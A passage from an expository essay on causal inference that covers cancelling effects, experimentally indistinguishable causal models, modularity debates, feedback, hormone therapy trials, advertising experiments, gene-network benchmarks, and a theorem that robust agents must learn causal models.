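Patients do better with the drug whether or not they bleed, but the drug makes bleeding about three times as common. The overall recovery rates are

Drug: 0.6875 × 60% + 0.3125 × 92% = 70%

No drug: 0.2188 × 20% + 0.7812 × 84% = 70%

A trial that records only recovery will show no difference, however many patients take part. If every patient also got a treatment that prevents bleeding, 92% would recover with the drug and 84% without it, so the benefit would appear. But researchers would have to suspect the bleeding before they thought to add that treatment.

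The earlier defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellations have measure zero, applies here too. Once five of the six percentages in the table are fixed, at most one value of the sixth makes the two routes cancel. Eberhardt cites a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek that extends this to any graph whose variables take finitely many values.

In a trial, effects that nearly cancel are almost as much of a problem as effects that cancel exactly. If the drug caused bleeding in 68% of patients instead of 68.75%, the recovery rate would be 70.24% with the drug and 70% without it. A trial would need about 570,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

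As with the back-up generator, the balance may also be no accident. People build thermostats to cancel the weather's influence on a room, and mammals evolved to keep their deep body temperature nearly constant. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple control system of this kind. If the system is a heater that increases its output while the room is too cold and reduces it while the room is too warm, the results are:

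| | Correlation | Direct causal link? |
|---|---|---|
| Heater output and room temperature | 0.002 | Yes |
| Outside conditions and room temperature | 0.043 | Yes |
| Outside conditions and heater output | −0.999 | No, only through room temperature |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. An investigator who relied on faithfulness would therefore connect the weather directly to the heater and leave out room temperature. Changing the strengths of the effects makes no difference, because the heater works harder in a draughtier house.

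Randomising alone does not solve the problem either. If an experimenter opens the windows on days chosen by coin toss, the room will stay at about the same temperature. Switching off the heater on some of those days would reveal the windows' effect. Kennaway accepts that experiments can uncover the causes in such systems, but points out that the clue may be a lack of correlation. If a room stays at 20°C with the windows open in January, something must be responding to the cold.

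### A direct effect that no trial detects

Hidden common causes can prevent experiments on one variable at a time from revealing the causal structure, even when faithfulness holds. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, describes two models that differ by a single arrow, from x to z. They give identical results when someone observes the system or sets any one variable, and different results only when someone sets both x and y. With y set to 1, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the chance that z is 1 from 77.75% to 80% in one model, and leaves it at 80% in the other.

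Eberhardt also constructed a pair of models, T (for triangle) and C (for chain), that even this experiment cannot separate. In the simplest version, two fair coins decide the hidden variables u and v, and everything else follows from them:

- x = 1 − u
- y = 1 if x or v is 1, and otherwise y = 0
- in C, z = 0 exactly when u, v and y are all 1
- in T, z = 0 exactly when u and y are both 1 and v differs from x.

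In a medical example, half of people carry gene U (u = 1) and half carry gene V (v = 1), independently, and nobody measures either gene. People with gene U dislike the taste of a drug and never take it by choice, while everyone else takes it (x = 1). Both the drug and gene V cause low blood pressure (y = 1). Some people with low blood pressure faint (z = 0). In C, they faint if they have both genes. In T, they faint if they have gene U and either have gene V or take the drug, but not both. The drug therefore directly affects fainting only in T.

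| What the experimenter does | Who faints in C | Who faints in T |
|---|---|---|
| Watches | People with both genes | People with both genes |
| Withholds the drug | People with both genes | People with both genes |
| Gives everyone the drug | People with both genes | People with U only |
| Keeps blood pressure low | People with both genes | People with both genes |
| Keeps blood pressure from being low | Nobody | Nobody |
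| Gives everyone the drug and keeps blood pressure low | People with both genes | People with U only |
| Withholds the drug and keeps blood pressure low | People with both genes | People with both genes |

The models disagree only when everyone gets the drug, and then only about *who* faints. A quarter of people have both genes and a quarter have U only, so an experimenter who can't see the genes finds that 25% faint under either model. Everyone on the drug has low blood pressure in both models, so measuring blood pressure doesn't help tell them apart. Causing or preventing fainting doesn't help either, since fainting affects neither of the other variables.

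The experimenter could also ask people whether they would normally take the drug before assigning it. Everyone who says no has gene U, but in both models half of them faint when given the drug. According to *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024), recording each variable's natural value and then setting it yields all the information available from interacting with the measured variables. T and C give the same results even under this procedure.

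In the bleeding example, two routes cancelled. Here, once the experimenter sets both the drug and blood pressure, only the direct route from the drug to fainting is left. Its effect disappears overall because it has opposite effects in two hidden groups. In T, with blood pressure kept low, the drug prevents fainting in people with both genes and causes it in people with only U.

This version needs exactly half the population to carry V. If 40% did, giving everyone the drug would make 20% faint in C and 30% in T. Eberhardt's main version, in which every step involves some chance, is less delicate. There, v is 1 in 40% of cases. For one combination of the other variables, the direct effect lowers the chance that z is 1 from 80% to 65% when v is 1 and raises it to 90% otherwise. The average is still 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 90% = 80%.

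Such matches still have measure zero. But Eberhardt shows that a T can match any C in which v makes no difference to y at one of the two values of x, and with a finite sample this condition only has to hold approximately.

Eberhardt's example is consistent with Ansanelli and colleagues' main theorem, which implies that experiments can always distinguish two graphs that differ by an arrow between measured variables. The theorem is about all the results that each graph could produce. T's graph can produce some results that C's cannot, but with Eberhardt's numbers it produces only results that C's graph can also produce.

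Experiments on the measured variables cannot distinguish some causal structures, whatever their parameter values. Suppose a drug changes a hidden hormone, which affects both sleep and appetite. No experiment on the drug, sleep and appetite can rule out that the drug affects sleep and appetite separately and that an unrelated hidden factor also affects both.

### What the example does to Woodward's definition

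Woodward counts a variable as a direct cause of an effect if changing it can change the effect while interventions hold every other variable in the chosen set fixed. In T, the drug is therefore not a direct cause of fainting when the set contains only the three measured variables, but it is when we add the two genes.

Adding variables usually removes a direct cause, as when smoking stops being a direct cause of cancer once airway damage is in the graph. Here, though, neither gene lies on a route from the drug to fainting. Eberhardt accepts that this is consistent, because the definition of a direct cause is always relative to a set of variables. It is still awkward for a theory meant to fit how scientists find causes, because a scientist who could run every randomised trial on the measured variables would conclude that the drug has no direct effect, even though it has one on half the population.

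Each way of repairing the definition has a cost:

- Woodward could require investigators to measure all common causes, but few real studies do. Randomising the drug and blood pressure also cuts both off from the genes already, which is a large part of the reason for experimenting.
- He could assume faithfulness in every experiment. That would exclude many systems in which nothing happens by chance, and probably many with feedback. It would also give up cases where experiments reveal effects that cancel in observational data.
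- He could assume that all effects are linear. No linear version of T can imitate a linear C, but many real effects aren't linear.
- He could let soft interventions count, and these can separate T from C. But an experimenter may have to know a lot about the system to use them.

As an example of the last problem, suppose everyone takes the drug and also eats a salty diet, which prevents low blood pressure in half of the people with gene V and in nobody else. Then 12.5% of people faint in C and 25% in T. If the diet instead works in half of the people without V and in nobody else, 25% faint in C and 12.5% in T. An experimenter who doesn't know whom the diet affects therefore can't use these figures to tell C from T.

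Woodward can also keep the definition and accept that the answer depends on what people measure. It is then unclear how to combine studies. A second team that measures gene V would find that the drug cuts fainting from 50% to zero among carriers and raises it from zero to 50% among everyone else. The first team would have found no effect, and both teams would be right. Eberhardt says the rules for combining such results still have to be worked out.

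Accepting the relativity seems to have the fewest drawbacks, as long as experimenters treat "no direct effect" as a claim about averages over whatever they left out. Eberhardt mainly asks defenders of the theory to state their extra assumptions. He also concludes that experiments cannot be a gold standard on their own, because what they reveal depends on those assumptions.

### Variables with more than one way to change

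Sometimes an experimenter changes exactly the intended variable and the variable itself is the trouble. Total cholesterol is an example that Spirtes and Scheines discussed in 2004. It includes low-density cholesterol (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol (HDL), which goes with a lower risk. Suppose that each extra 10 units of LDL adds 2 points to a person's risk score and each extra 10 units of HDL removes 3. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units then changes the score by

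- +2 if all of the increase is LDL
- −3 if all of it is HDL
- −0.5 if it is half of each.

Setting total cholesterol therefore has no single effect. Two laboratories could each randomly assign a diet that raises it by 10 units and report opposite results without either making a mistake, because randomizing who gets the diet doesn't control which kind of cholesterol the diet raises.

Surprisingly, observation gives a clearer answer than intervention here. The risk among people observed to have high total cholesterol is a definite number, because it averages over the mixtures of LDL and HDL in that population. Setting total cholesterol leaves the mixture unspecified, so it does not determine a single risk.

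Studying LDL and HDL separately would solve this problem, but it requires knowing that total cholesterol has parts that act differently. Investigators often start with a crude measure because it is the only one they have. If experiments give different results when they change the same variable by different means, the variable may be combining such parts. Spirtes and Scheines worked out conditions under which investigators can still reliably predict the effects of some manipulations, even if they can't rule out this kind of ambiguity.

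### Hitting more than the target

In gene editing, the unintended cuts mentioned earlier can mislead experimenters. Suppose gene B speeds up cell growth and gene A has no effect on it, but an edit aimed at A also disables B in 20% of cell lines. The edited lines will grow more slowly on average, and an experimenter who compares them with unedited lines will wrongly conclude that A affects growth. Randomly choosing which lines to edit doesn't prevent this, because the unintended cuts happen after the lines are chosen.

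If the experimenter sequences the cells and finds which lines lost B, those lines can be compared separately. But the experimenter still has to plan experiments whose targets are partly random. In Choo and colleagues' model, each available action has known probabilities of hitting each combination of variables, and the experimenter sees afterwards which ones it hit. They consider the known probabilities realistic for CRISPR, the most widely used editing tool, because the DNA sequence of the intended gene indicates which other genes might also be edited.

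Suppose an edit hits A with probability 90% and B, independently, with probability 20%. The chance of hitting exactly one of them, which would reveal the direction of an arrow between them, is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

so it takes about 1.35 attempts on average. If the edit always hit both genes, repeating it would never help, and the experimenter would need a different edit.

Choo and colleagues prove that confirming a guess about the whole graph is equivalent to a known problem, which resembles filling a sticker album from random packs at the lowest expected cost. A fast method can do this for at most the minimum cost times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, N. Finding the graph without a guess is harder, and for some graphs every method needs on the order of N times as many attempts as confirming the right answer would take.

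These results also assume that observational data have already identified the Markov equivalence class. Experimenters who don't know which variables an intervention directly changed need the methods for unknown targets described earlier.

### Mechanisms that share their parts

Erasing the arrows into one variable while keeping everything else the same requires that mechanisms can change one at a time. Philosophers call this property modularity, and some, including Woodward and Daniel Hausman, have treated it as central to causation. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that many ordinary systems lack it.

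In one of Cartwright's examples, a toaster's lever pushes open the rack that holds the toast. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but the two are bolted together, so nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster is intact. She argues that counting the bolt as a further cause that an experimenter could change confuses the causes operating inside a toaster with the reason the toaster has those causal laws.

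She also imagines a bomb inside a vacuum, sealed so well that nobody can interfere with one step of its mechanism without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a bomb or the steps inside it would not be causes and effects, and neither is easy to believe.

Her carburettor example, from *Causation*, matters more for experimenters. A carburettor mixes air and fuel for an engine, and the shape of a single chamber determines how airflow, air pressure and fuel depend on one another. Widening the chamber's narrow section to let more fuel through would also weaken the pressure drop that sucks the fuel in, and so would probably defeat its purpose. Engineers make one part do several jobs to save space and material, so they can't change one of these causal laws without changing others.

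According to Cartwright, Hausman answers that the complete cause of anything is very complicated, so any two factors will probably have some causes they don't share. Someone could use those causes to change each factor separately. Cartwright finds this plausible for one-off events, but not for systems whose repeatable behaviour depends on a single underlying structure.

Hausman and Woodward also argue more generally, in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), that the causal Markov condition is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who gives up the condition must also give up the idea. Modularity is a premise of the argument. After Cartwright criticised the argument, they acknowledged gaps in it and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). A companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov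 condition* (2004), adds that violations of the condition would conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

Cartwright (2006) remained unconvinced in *From metaphysics to method*. She thinks their premise is really that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, not that people can use causes to manipulate effects. She also considers the proof invalid.

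Cartwright's toaster example seems weaker than her carburettor example. A mechanic could saw the rack off the lever, and Woodward's account needs only a clear answer about what would then happen. The carburettor example is harder to answer because it is unclear how anyone could alter the airflow through a chamber without changing how the pressure in it behaves. Cartwright still wants to keep modularity, and she thinks it makes good sense to ask what would happen under an intervention in systems that have it.

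Experimenters can sometimes work out a cause's effect even when they can't change that cause separately. Suppose the antidepressant from the earlier example, which improves mood but also makes people sleepy, raises mood by 2 points and adds 50 minutes of sleep, and other studies show that drowsiness accounts for 30 of those minutes. If the effects simply add up, mood accounts for the other 20, or 10 minutes per point. Cartwright points out that the usual test also requires the experimenter to know the effect of the side route, which in that test is zero.

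She also rejects the claim that trusting a randomised trial means accepting the causal Markov condition. She says weaker assumptions are enough to prove that an ideal trial gives correct results, even in typical cases where the condition fails. If so, her criticisms apply less to experiments than to methods that infer the whole graph from independences.

### Feedback

Feedback can make even the size of a direct effect unclear. Suppose a new sign brings a café 10 extra customers every month, and half of each month's customers return the next month. The sign adds 10 customers in the first month, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and the monthly increase approaches 20. The sign's direct effect could be 10 or 20, depending on whether it includes returning customers. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer use a convention that gives 20, because it includes a variable's effect on itself but excludes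 feedback through other measured variables.

Timing can also hide an effect completely. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies systems in which a lasting change produces only a temporary response. One example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Suppose 10 litres a minute flow in and out, and the water is 10 centimetres deep. When someone half-closes the drain, the outflow drops to 5 litres a minute, so the water rises, and the greater depth pushes more water out. In a simple model where outflow is proportional to depth, the water settles at 20 centimetres and the outflow returns to 10 litres a minute.

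If an experimenter assigns drain sizes at random but measures only after the water level has settled, they will find that drain size affects depth but not outflow. Measurements taken in the first few minutes would show a large effect on outflow.

The settled measurements can also make an arrow appear reversed. Across many baths with different taps and drains, the settled outflow is independent of drain size, while depth depends on both. Depth therefore looks like an unshielded collider, with an arrow from outflow to depth, even though depth drives the outflow. Blom and Mooij suggest that this kind of reversal may explain why causal discovery programs sometimes disagree with biologists' accepted diagrams of how proteins in cells affect one another.

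They give conditions for recognising this behaviour from a system's equations or from experiments on its settled state. Other methods for graphs with loops are less useful for thermostats. Kennaway examined several attempts to extend causal discovery to feedback and found that each one's assumptions excluded control systems.

Frequent measurement can help where randomising does not. The current into a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, depends on how fast the voltage across it is changing. A high voltage is as likely to be falling as rising, so voltage and current are uncorrelated even though the voltage completely determines the current. Kennaway simulated a randomly varying voltage and found almost no trace of the connection in widely spaced readings, but could detect it when the readings were close enough together to track the voltage's rises and falls.

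## What interventions have added in medicine, advertising and biology

When researchers have studied the same question both with and without an experiment, comparing the results shows how much the experiment added. The best-known case is hormone therapy after menopause. Millions of women took it partly because observational studies suggested that it protected the heart, but a large trial later found the opposite.

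### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors prescribe oestrogen, often with a second hormone, progestin, to relieve the symptoms of menopause. In the 1990s they also recommended it to prevent heart disease. Most of the evidence came from cohort studies, which follow people over time and compare those who take a treatment with those who don't. The most influential study followed 122,000 American nurses from 1976. *In Praise of Randomisation* (Colquhoun, 2011) reports that nearly all of more than thirty observational studies found less coronary heart disease among women taking oestrogen, and that a combined analysis put the reduction at 44%.

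The Women's Health Initiative trial randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either oestrogen plus progestin or a dummy pill. After an average of 5.2 years, the investigators stopped the trial because breast cancer seemed more common among the women on hormones. These women also had 29% more coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%), with about 36 cases a year per 10,000 women, compared with 29 on the dummy pill.

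One explanation is confounding, since women who chose to take hormones were healthier than those who did not. Another is that the cohort studies began following most women too late in their hormone use. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* notes that in the trials, hormones raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, but the relative risk then fell. The cohort studies began with women who were already taking hormones, and most of them had passed this early period of higher risk.

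Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 untreated women have 10 heart attacks a year, or 50 over five years. Another 1,000 women start treatment and have 30 in the first year, then 8 a year because some of the most vulnerable have already had theirs. That makes 62 over five years, so treatment raises the risk by 24%. But a study that enrols women after their first year of treatment would compare 8 attacks a year with 10 and find a 20% reduction.

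The Women's Health Initiative also followed women outside the trial, who chose for themselves whether to take hormones. When researchers grouped these women by how long they had been taking hormones, the results for heart disease were consistent with the trial. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the trial measured the effect of starting hormones, while the cohort studies compared women who were still taking them with women who were not.

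Age at the start of treatment also seems to matter. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives these results from the trial of oestrogen plus progestin:

| Years since menopause | Risk of heart disease relative to dummy pill |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.89 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.22 |
| 20 or more | 1.71 |

These comparisons are still randomised, because chance decided who got hormones within each group too. But the whole trial had only 286 cases of heart disease, so the figure for each group is imprecise, and 0.89 is weak evidence that hormones protect women who start early.

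*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a recent review, notes that most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, and that younger women may face a different risk. It also reports that another trial, of oestrogen alone, found no significant increase in heart disease. Trials and observational studies still disagree on some outcomes. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covered 26 trials and 47 observational studies, and both kinds found more blood clots in the veins among hormone users. But the observational studies found 21% fewer heart attacks, while the trials found 14% more strokes. The women in the trials were older and had more existing illnesses.

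So better analysis of observational data could have prevented part of the original mistake. However, the cohort studies had given consistent results for years before the trial gave researchers a reason to look for the flaw.

### Imitating drug trials with medical records

Researchers now try to avoid such mistakes through target trial emulation, in which they design an observational study to copy a particular trial. They specify who could have joined the trial, which treatments it compared and when follow-up began. They then find patients in medical records who fit these criteria, measure follow-up from the day each one started treatment, and adjust for recorded differences between the groups.

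A project called RCT-DUPLICATE did this for 32 drug trials, using three American insurance databases. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the researchers chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules could be found in insurance claims. Choosing trials this way made success more likely than for an arbitrary trial. The correlation between the copies' results and the trials' was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Among the 16 closest copies it was 0.93, though the researchers made that comparison only after the main analysis.

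Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 such pairs, including most of RCT-DUPLICATE's, and found weaker agreement:

| | All 106 pairs | 62 closest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trials | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 79% | 87% |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
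| Same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

The copies were not biased in one direction overall, but a single study can still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel only in the average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covered 29 earlier reviews, most of them from before emulation became common, and found the same pattern. The average difference from trials was small, but 43% of comparisons had differences it classed as extreme.

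Agreement was worse when the records could not reproduce some feature of the trial. For example, insurance claims don't show drugs that patients start in hospital, and some trials require patients to stop their existing medicines on the day they start a new one, which few patients in ordinary care do. Slow-acting drugs are also a problem, probably because patients outside trials tend to stop taking them sooner. Two of the copies used records in which 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and both matched the trial poorly.

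Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreements come mainly from such mismatches, not from an inherent weakness of observational data. Their evidence only partly supports this, because their final statistical model explained about 10% of the variation in agreement. All the copies were also made after the trials had published their results, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol. Researchers who already know a trial's result may favor the analysis that reproduces it, even unintentionally.

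### Advertising on Facebook

In the drug studies, doctors and patients decided who got each treatment, whereas on Facebook a program decides who sees an advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond to it. This creates severe confounding, because the people most likely to see an ad for running shoes may be those who were about to buy some anyway.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether rich data could correct for this. They used 663 advertising trials run on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial had 7.3 million users. Each trial had a test group, whose members could see the ad, and a control group, whose members couldn't. The researchers then ignored the control group and tried to recover the ad's effect by comparing people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't.

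They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, interests, earlier responses to the advertiser and Facebook's predictions of how the user would respond. One method, propensity score matching, compared users with about the same estimated chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, predicted both who would see the ad and who would respond, then estimated the effect from what those predictions left unexplained. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased each outcome among people who saw it.

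| Outcome | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose 1,050 people who saw an ad bought the product. A lift of 5% means that 1,000 of them would have bought it anyway, so the ad produced 50 sales. A lift of 24% would mean that only 847 would have bought anyway and the ad produced 203 sales. An advertiser who relied on the better of the two observational methods would credit the ad with four times as many sales as it caused.

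The estimates were closer when a campaign targeted new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also improved when a trial had more users and when a smaller share of the test group saw the ad, which left more people who hadn't seen it for comparison.

Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. Each time Facebook can show someone an ad, it runs an automated auction, and what it knows about the user at that moment helps determine the winner. It doesn't keep most of this information, because storing it for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive. The stored data therefore lack confounders that were available during the auction, so causal sufficiency fails. Gordon and colleagues support this explanation with a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that did match a trial's result. Tunuguntla had built a system for bidding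 on ads and so had detailed records of the auctions.

This may also explain why observational drug studies came closer to trial results than observational advertising studies did. A doctor's reasons for choosing between two similar drugs may have little to do with the outcome, or may appear in the patient's records, whereas an advertising system is designed to choose people by their expected outcome.

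### A signalling network in immune cells

In the studies so far, researchers estimated how much one known cause affects one outcome. Causal discovery also requires finding out which variables affect which, and a small network inside human immune cells has become a standard test of methods for doing this.

In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues published measurements of 11 molecules, including proteins, that pass signals inside a type of white blood cell. *Reconstruction of Cellular Signal Transduction Networks Using Perturbation Assays and Linear Programming* describes the data as coming from nine experimental conditions, four that stimulated the cells and five that inhibited something in them. The instrument measured all 11 molecules in each cell separately, which showed how they varied together from cell to cell. Sachs and colleagues inferred a network from these measurements, and later researchers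 have used it as a reference.

*Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* tested what the perturbed cells contribute by applying Sachs and colleagues' method to small parts of the data. One analysis used 1,200 records from two conditions that targeted none of the 11 molecules. The other used 600 of those records and 600 from cells given a drug that inhibits the protein Akt, one of the 11. The second analysis found more of the links in the reference network. Both used the same number of records, so the improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount. Leaving out the perturbed cells meant missing real links as well as losing information about their direction.

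However, the study also found that pooling the two conditions introduced false links. Learning a network from each experiment separately and combining the results by vote produced fewer. The false links likely arise because a drug may change more than its intended target. If it does, the experiment a cell came from becomes a hidden common cause, in the pooled sample, of everything the drug changed.

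This is encouraging for the theory, but it is one comparison on a small subset of a small network. Biologists' knowledge of the network may also be incomplete, so some of the "false" links could be real.

### Hundreds of genes at once

Gene editing has since made this kind of test possible on a much larger scale. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) assembled data on more than 300,000 human cells from two laboratory cell lines. In most of the cells, an editing tool had reduced the activity of one gene. The experiments targeted 622 genes in one cell line and 383 in the other, and about 22,000 unedited cells served as observational data.

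Methods that use the edited cells did not do much better than methods that don't, although in theory they should have. One of the clearest comparisons is between two closely related programs, GES and GIES, which both add and remove arrows until the graph fits the data as well as possible. GES uses only observational data, and GIES is Hauser and Bühlmann's extension of it to interventions. GIES did no better than GES in either cell line.

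Nobody knows the true graph of these genes, so CausalBench scores a predicted link from gene A to gene B by how much B's activity changes in cells where A was knocked down. It uses cells that the programs did not see. In updated results, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, report average scores on this measure, where higher is better:

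| Method | Uses edited cells? | First cell line | Second cell line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.144 |
| Mean Difference | Yes | 0.590 | 0.712 |

Mean Difference is a very simple method that came from a 2023 public competition to make better use of the edited cells. For each pair of genes, A and B, it compares B's average activity in cells where A was knocked down with B's average activity in unedited cells, then lists the pairs with the largest differences. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes another of the competition's top methods, which improved steadily as it received more data from edited cells. With 5% of those data, 81% of its 1,000 strongest links in the first cell line passed a test of whether knocking down A changed B, and with all of the data, 99.5% passed.

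Interventions helped a great deal once programs used them well, but these scores show less about causal graphs than they seem to. If A affects B and B affects C, knocking down A changes C, and Mean Difference may list a link from A to C. CausalBench's score rewards that link because it measures A's total effect on C. Mean Difference doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones, and a method can score very well without doing so.

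Chevalley and colleagues also compared the predicted links with databases of known interactions between genes and proteins, and the competition's methods again did well. The comparison provides useful independent evidence, but the networks CausalBench builds from those databases mostly show that two genes interact, not which one affects the other. They are therefore a poor test of direction, which interventions should be best at revealing.

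### Which assumption failed

Chevalley and colleagues suggest that the older methods failed because they assume there are no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. Genes often regulate each other in loops, and the data leave out many genes. Some programs also could not handle hundreds of genes, so the researchers had to analyse them in small, separate groups. Any gene outside a group then became a possible hidden cause of the genes inside it.

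Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, show that this can't be the whole explanation. They tested five methods on simulated gene networks that had no loops and whose true structure they knew. With ten genes and perfect measurements, all the methods that used interventions beat the one that did not. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best interventional method scored 0.92, another interventional method, GIES, scored 0.76, and the method without interventions scored 0.53.

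Machines that measure gene activity in a single cell often miss a gene's activity altogether. Adding this kind of error made two of the best methods much worse, even though the graph still had no loops. With 40 genes and realistic errors, Mean Difference did best.

A calculation shows how measurement error can do this. In the earlier chain A → B → C, each variable matches the one before it 80% of the time, and here the variables are genes that are either on or off. If a biologist could measure B perfectly, A would not help predict C among cells with the same value of B, so the biologist could conclude that A had no direct link to C.

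Now suppose the measurement of B is right only 80% of the time. Among cells where B appears to be on, C is on in 76% of those where A is on and 50% of those where A is off. A still helps to predict C, so a program that treats the measurements as exact will add an arrow from A to C. The true activity of B is now an unmeasured variable, as air pressure is when the weather diary records it only as "high" or "low".

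Mean Difference is less vulnerable to measurement error because it never holds B fixed. It compares averages between edited and unedited cells, and errors that are equally common in both groups make a real difference harder to see but do not create a false one. Apart from the risk of off-target edits, it needs little more than the assumptions of an ordinary randomised trial. The older programs also require accurate measurements of every relevant variable. Causal sufficiency, if it includes accurate measurement, therefore explains more of the results than any other assumption, though feedback and the number of genes matter too.

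On real data from skin cancer cells, Sprengel and Velten found that the methods barely agreed. When they analysed all 221 edited genes, no two networks shared more than 4.8% of the links that appeared in either. With so little overlap, at most one of the networks can be nearly right, and perhaps none is.

### Separating direct effects from total ones

Newer methods try to recover direct effects without the assumptions that caused the earlier problems. Hyttinen and colleagues' result for linear systems implies that direct effects can be recovered from total effects when experiments perturb each gene in turn. In *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025) inferred a network of 788 genes from genes' responses to edits.

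Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, go further by allowing feedback and modelling measurement error separately from the cell's own randomness. In their model, each cell has settled into a steady pattern of activity, and an edit changes the cell's mechanisms, moving it to a new steady pattern. They approximate these mechanisms with a table of direct effects between genes.

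The researchers checked the table's 50 strongest links to see whether knocking down the first gene changed the second. It did for 66% of them, compared with about 14% of gene pairs in general. The model also made useful predictions about genes whose edits the researchers had left out of its training data. For the strongest of those links, a change was 2.7 times as likely as usual.

This is good evidence that the model has learned something about causes, but only weak evidence that the links are direct, because an indirect effect would pass the same test. A third of the strongest links failed it. Some of those links could be real, with effects that were too small to detect or that cancelled out, but many are probably errors. Tests of the method on simulated linear systems are more informative about direct effects because the true links were known. In those tests, the method recovered most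 of the links when every gene had been perturbed.

Laboratories can't perturb every combination of genes in every kind of cell, so some researchers hope that computer models could predict the results of the missing experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding predicted edits to real ones reduced the number of links that the competition's best methods missed. But Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested four other models and concluded that the models' predictions exaggerate the effects of edits and make the causal network harder to recover. The two findings are compatible, because exaggerated effects would make a program report more links, including both false ones and real ones it would otherwise miss.

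## What an agent must know to cope with change

A computer model that predicts the effects of untried gene edits has to be right about changes that are missing from its data. Doctors face the same problem when they move to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment, and so do firms when a new tax changes what their customers can afford. Observation usually leaves several causal graphs possible, and these imply different effects for the same change. It is less obvious whether an agent has to know the right graph to cope well with change.

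Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it chooses almost as well as possible after a large set of interventions on them. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems adapt to new tasks although nobody built a causal graph into them. They may cope with some changes without a causal model, but they must learn one to perform that well across such a large set. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to a person, an animal or a program.

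### The decision task

The task consists of the environment's variables, a decision, and a utility, which is a number measuring how good the result is. The agent sees some or none of the variables and then decides. Its regret is how far its average utility falls below that of the best possible way of deciding.

The changes the agent has to cope with are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Setting everyone's income to $30,000 and adding $10,000 to everyone's income are both local. Doubling the income of people in poor health is not local, because it adds an arrow from health to income, which would create a loop if income already affects health. Local interventions make sense whatever the graph is. They can also be mixed, with chance deciding which cases get which intervention.

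Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any part of the environment that matters to the utility. A forecaster who predicts rain does not change the weather, for example.
- The best choice depends on the environment. If one choice were best in every situation, an agent could always make it and would not need to know anything.

They also assume that the environment's variables include all common causes, although the agent need not be able to see them.

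### Two diseases and a painkiller

One of Richens and Everitt's examples involves a doctor and two hidden diseases, and some invented numbers show how the proof works. Suppose diseases X and Y follow the 80% table, so each affects half of the patients, and 80% of patients have both or neither. The doctor can't test for either disease and has to decide whether to give a whole ward a painkiller. The drug relieves 5 points of pain in patients with Y and 1 point in patients with X, but its side effects cost every patient 2 points. The net benefit is therefore

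| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | −2 | +3 |
| With X | −1 | +4 |

On an ordinary ward, the average benefit is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = +1 point, so the doctor should give the drug. This is true whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

Now suppose that a new treatment removes X from everyone, early enough to prevent anything X would have caused.

- If X causes Y, only 20% of patients now have Y. The average benefit is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, so the doctor should stop giving the painkiller.
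- If Y causes X, half of the patients still have Y. The average benefit is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = +0.5, so the doctor should continue.

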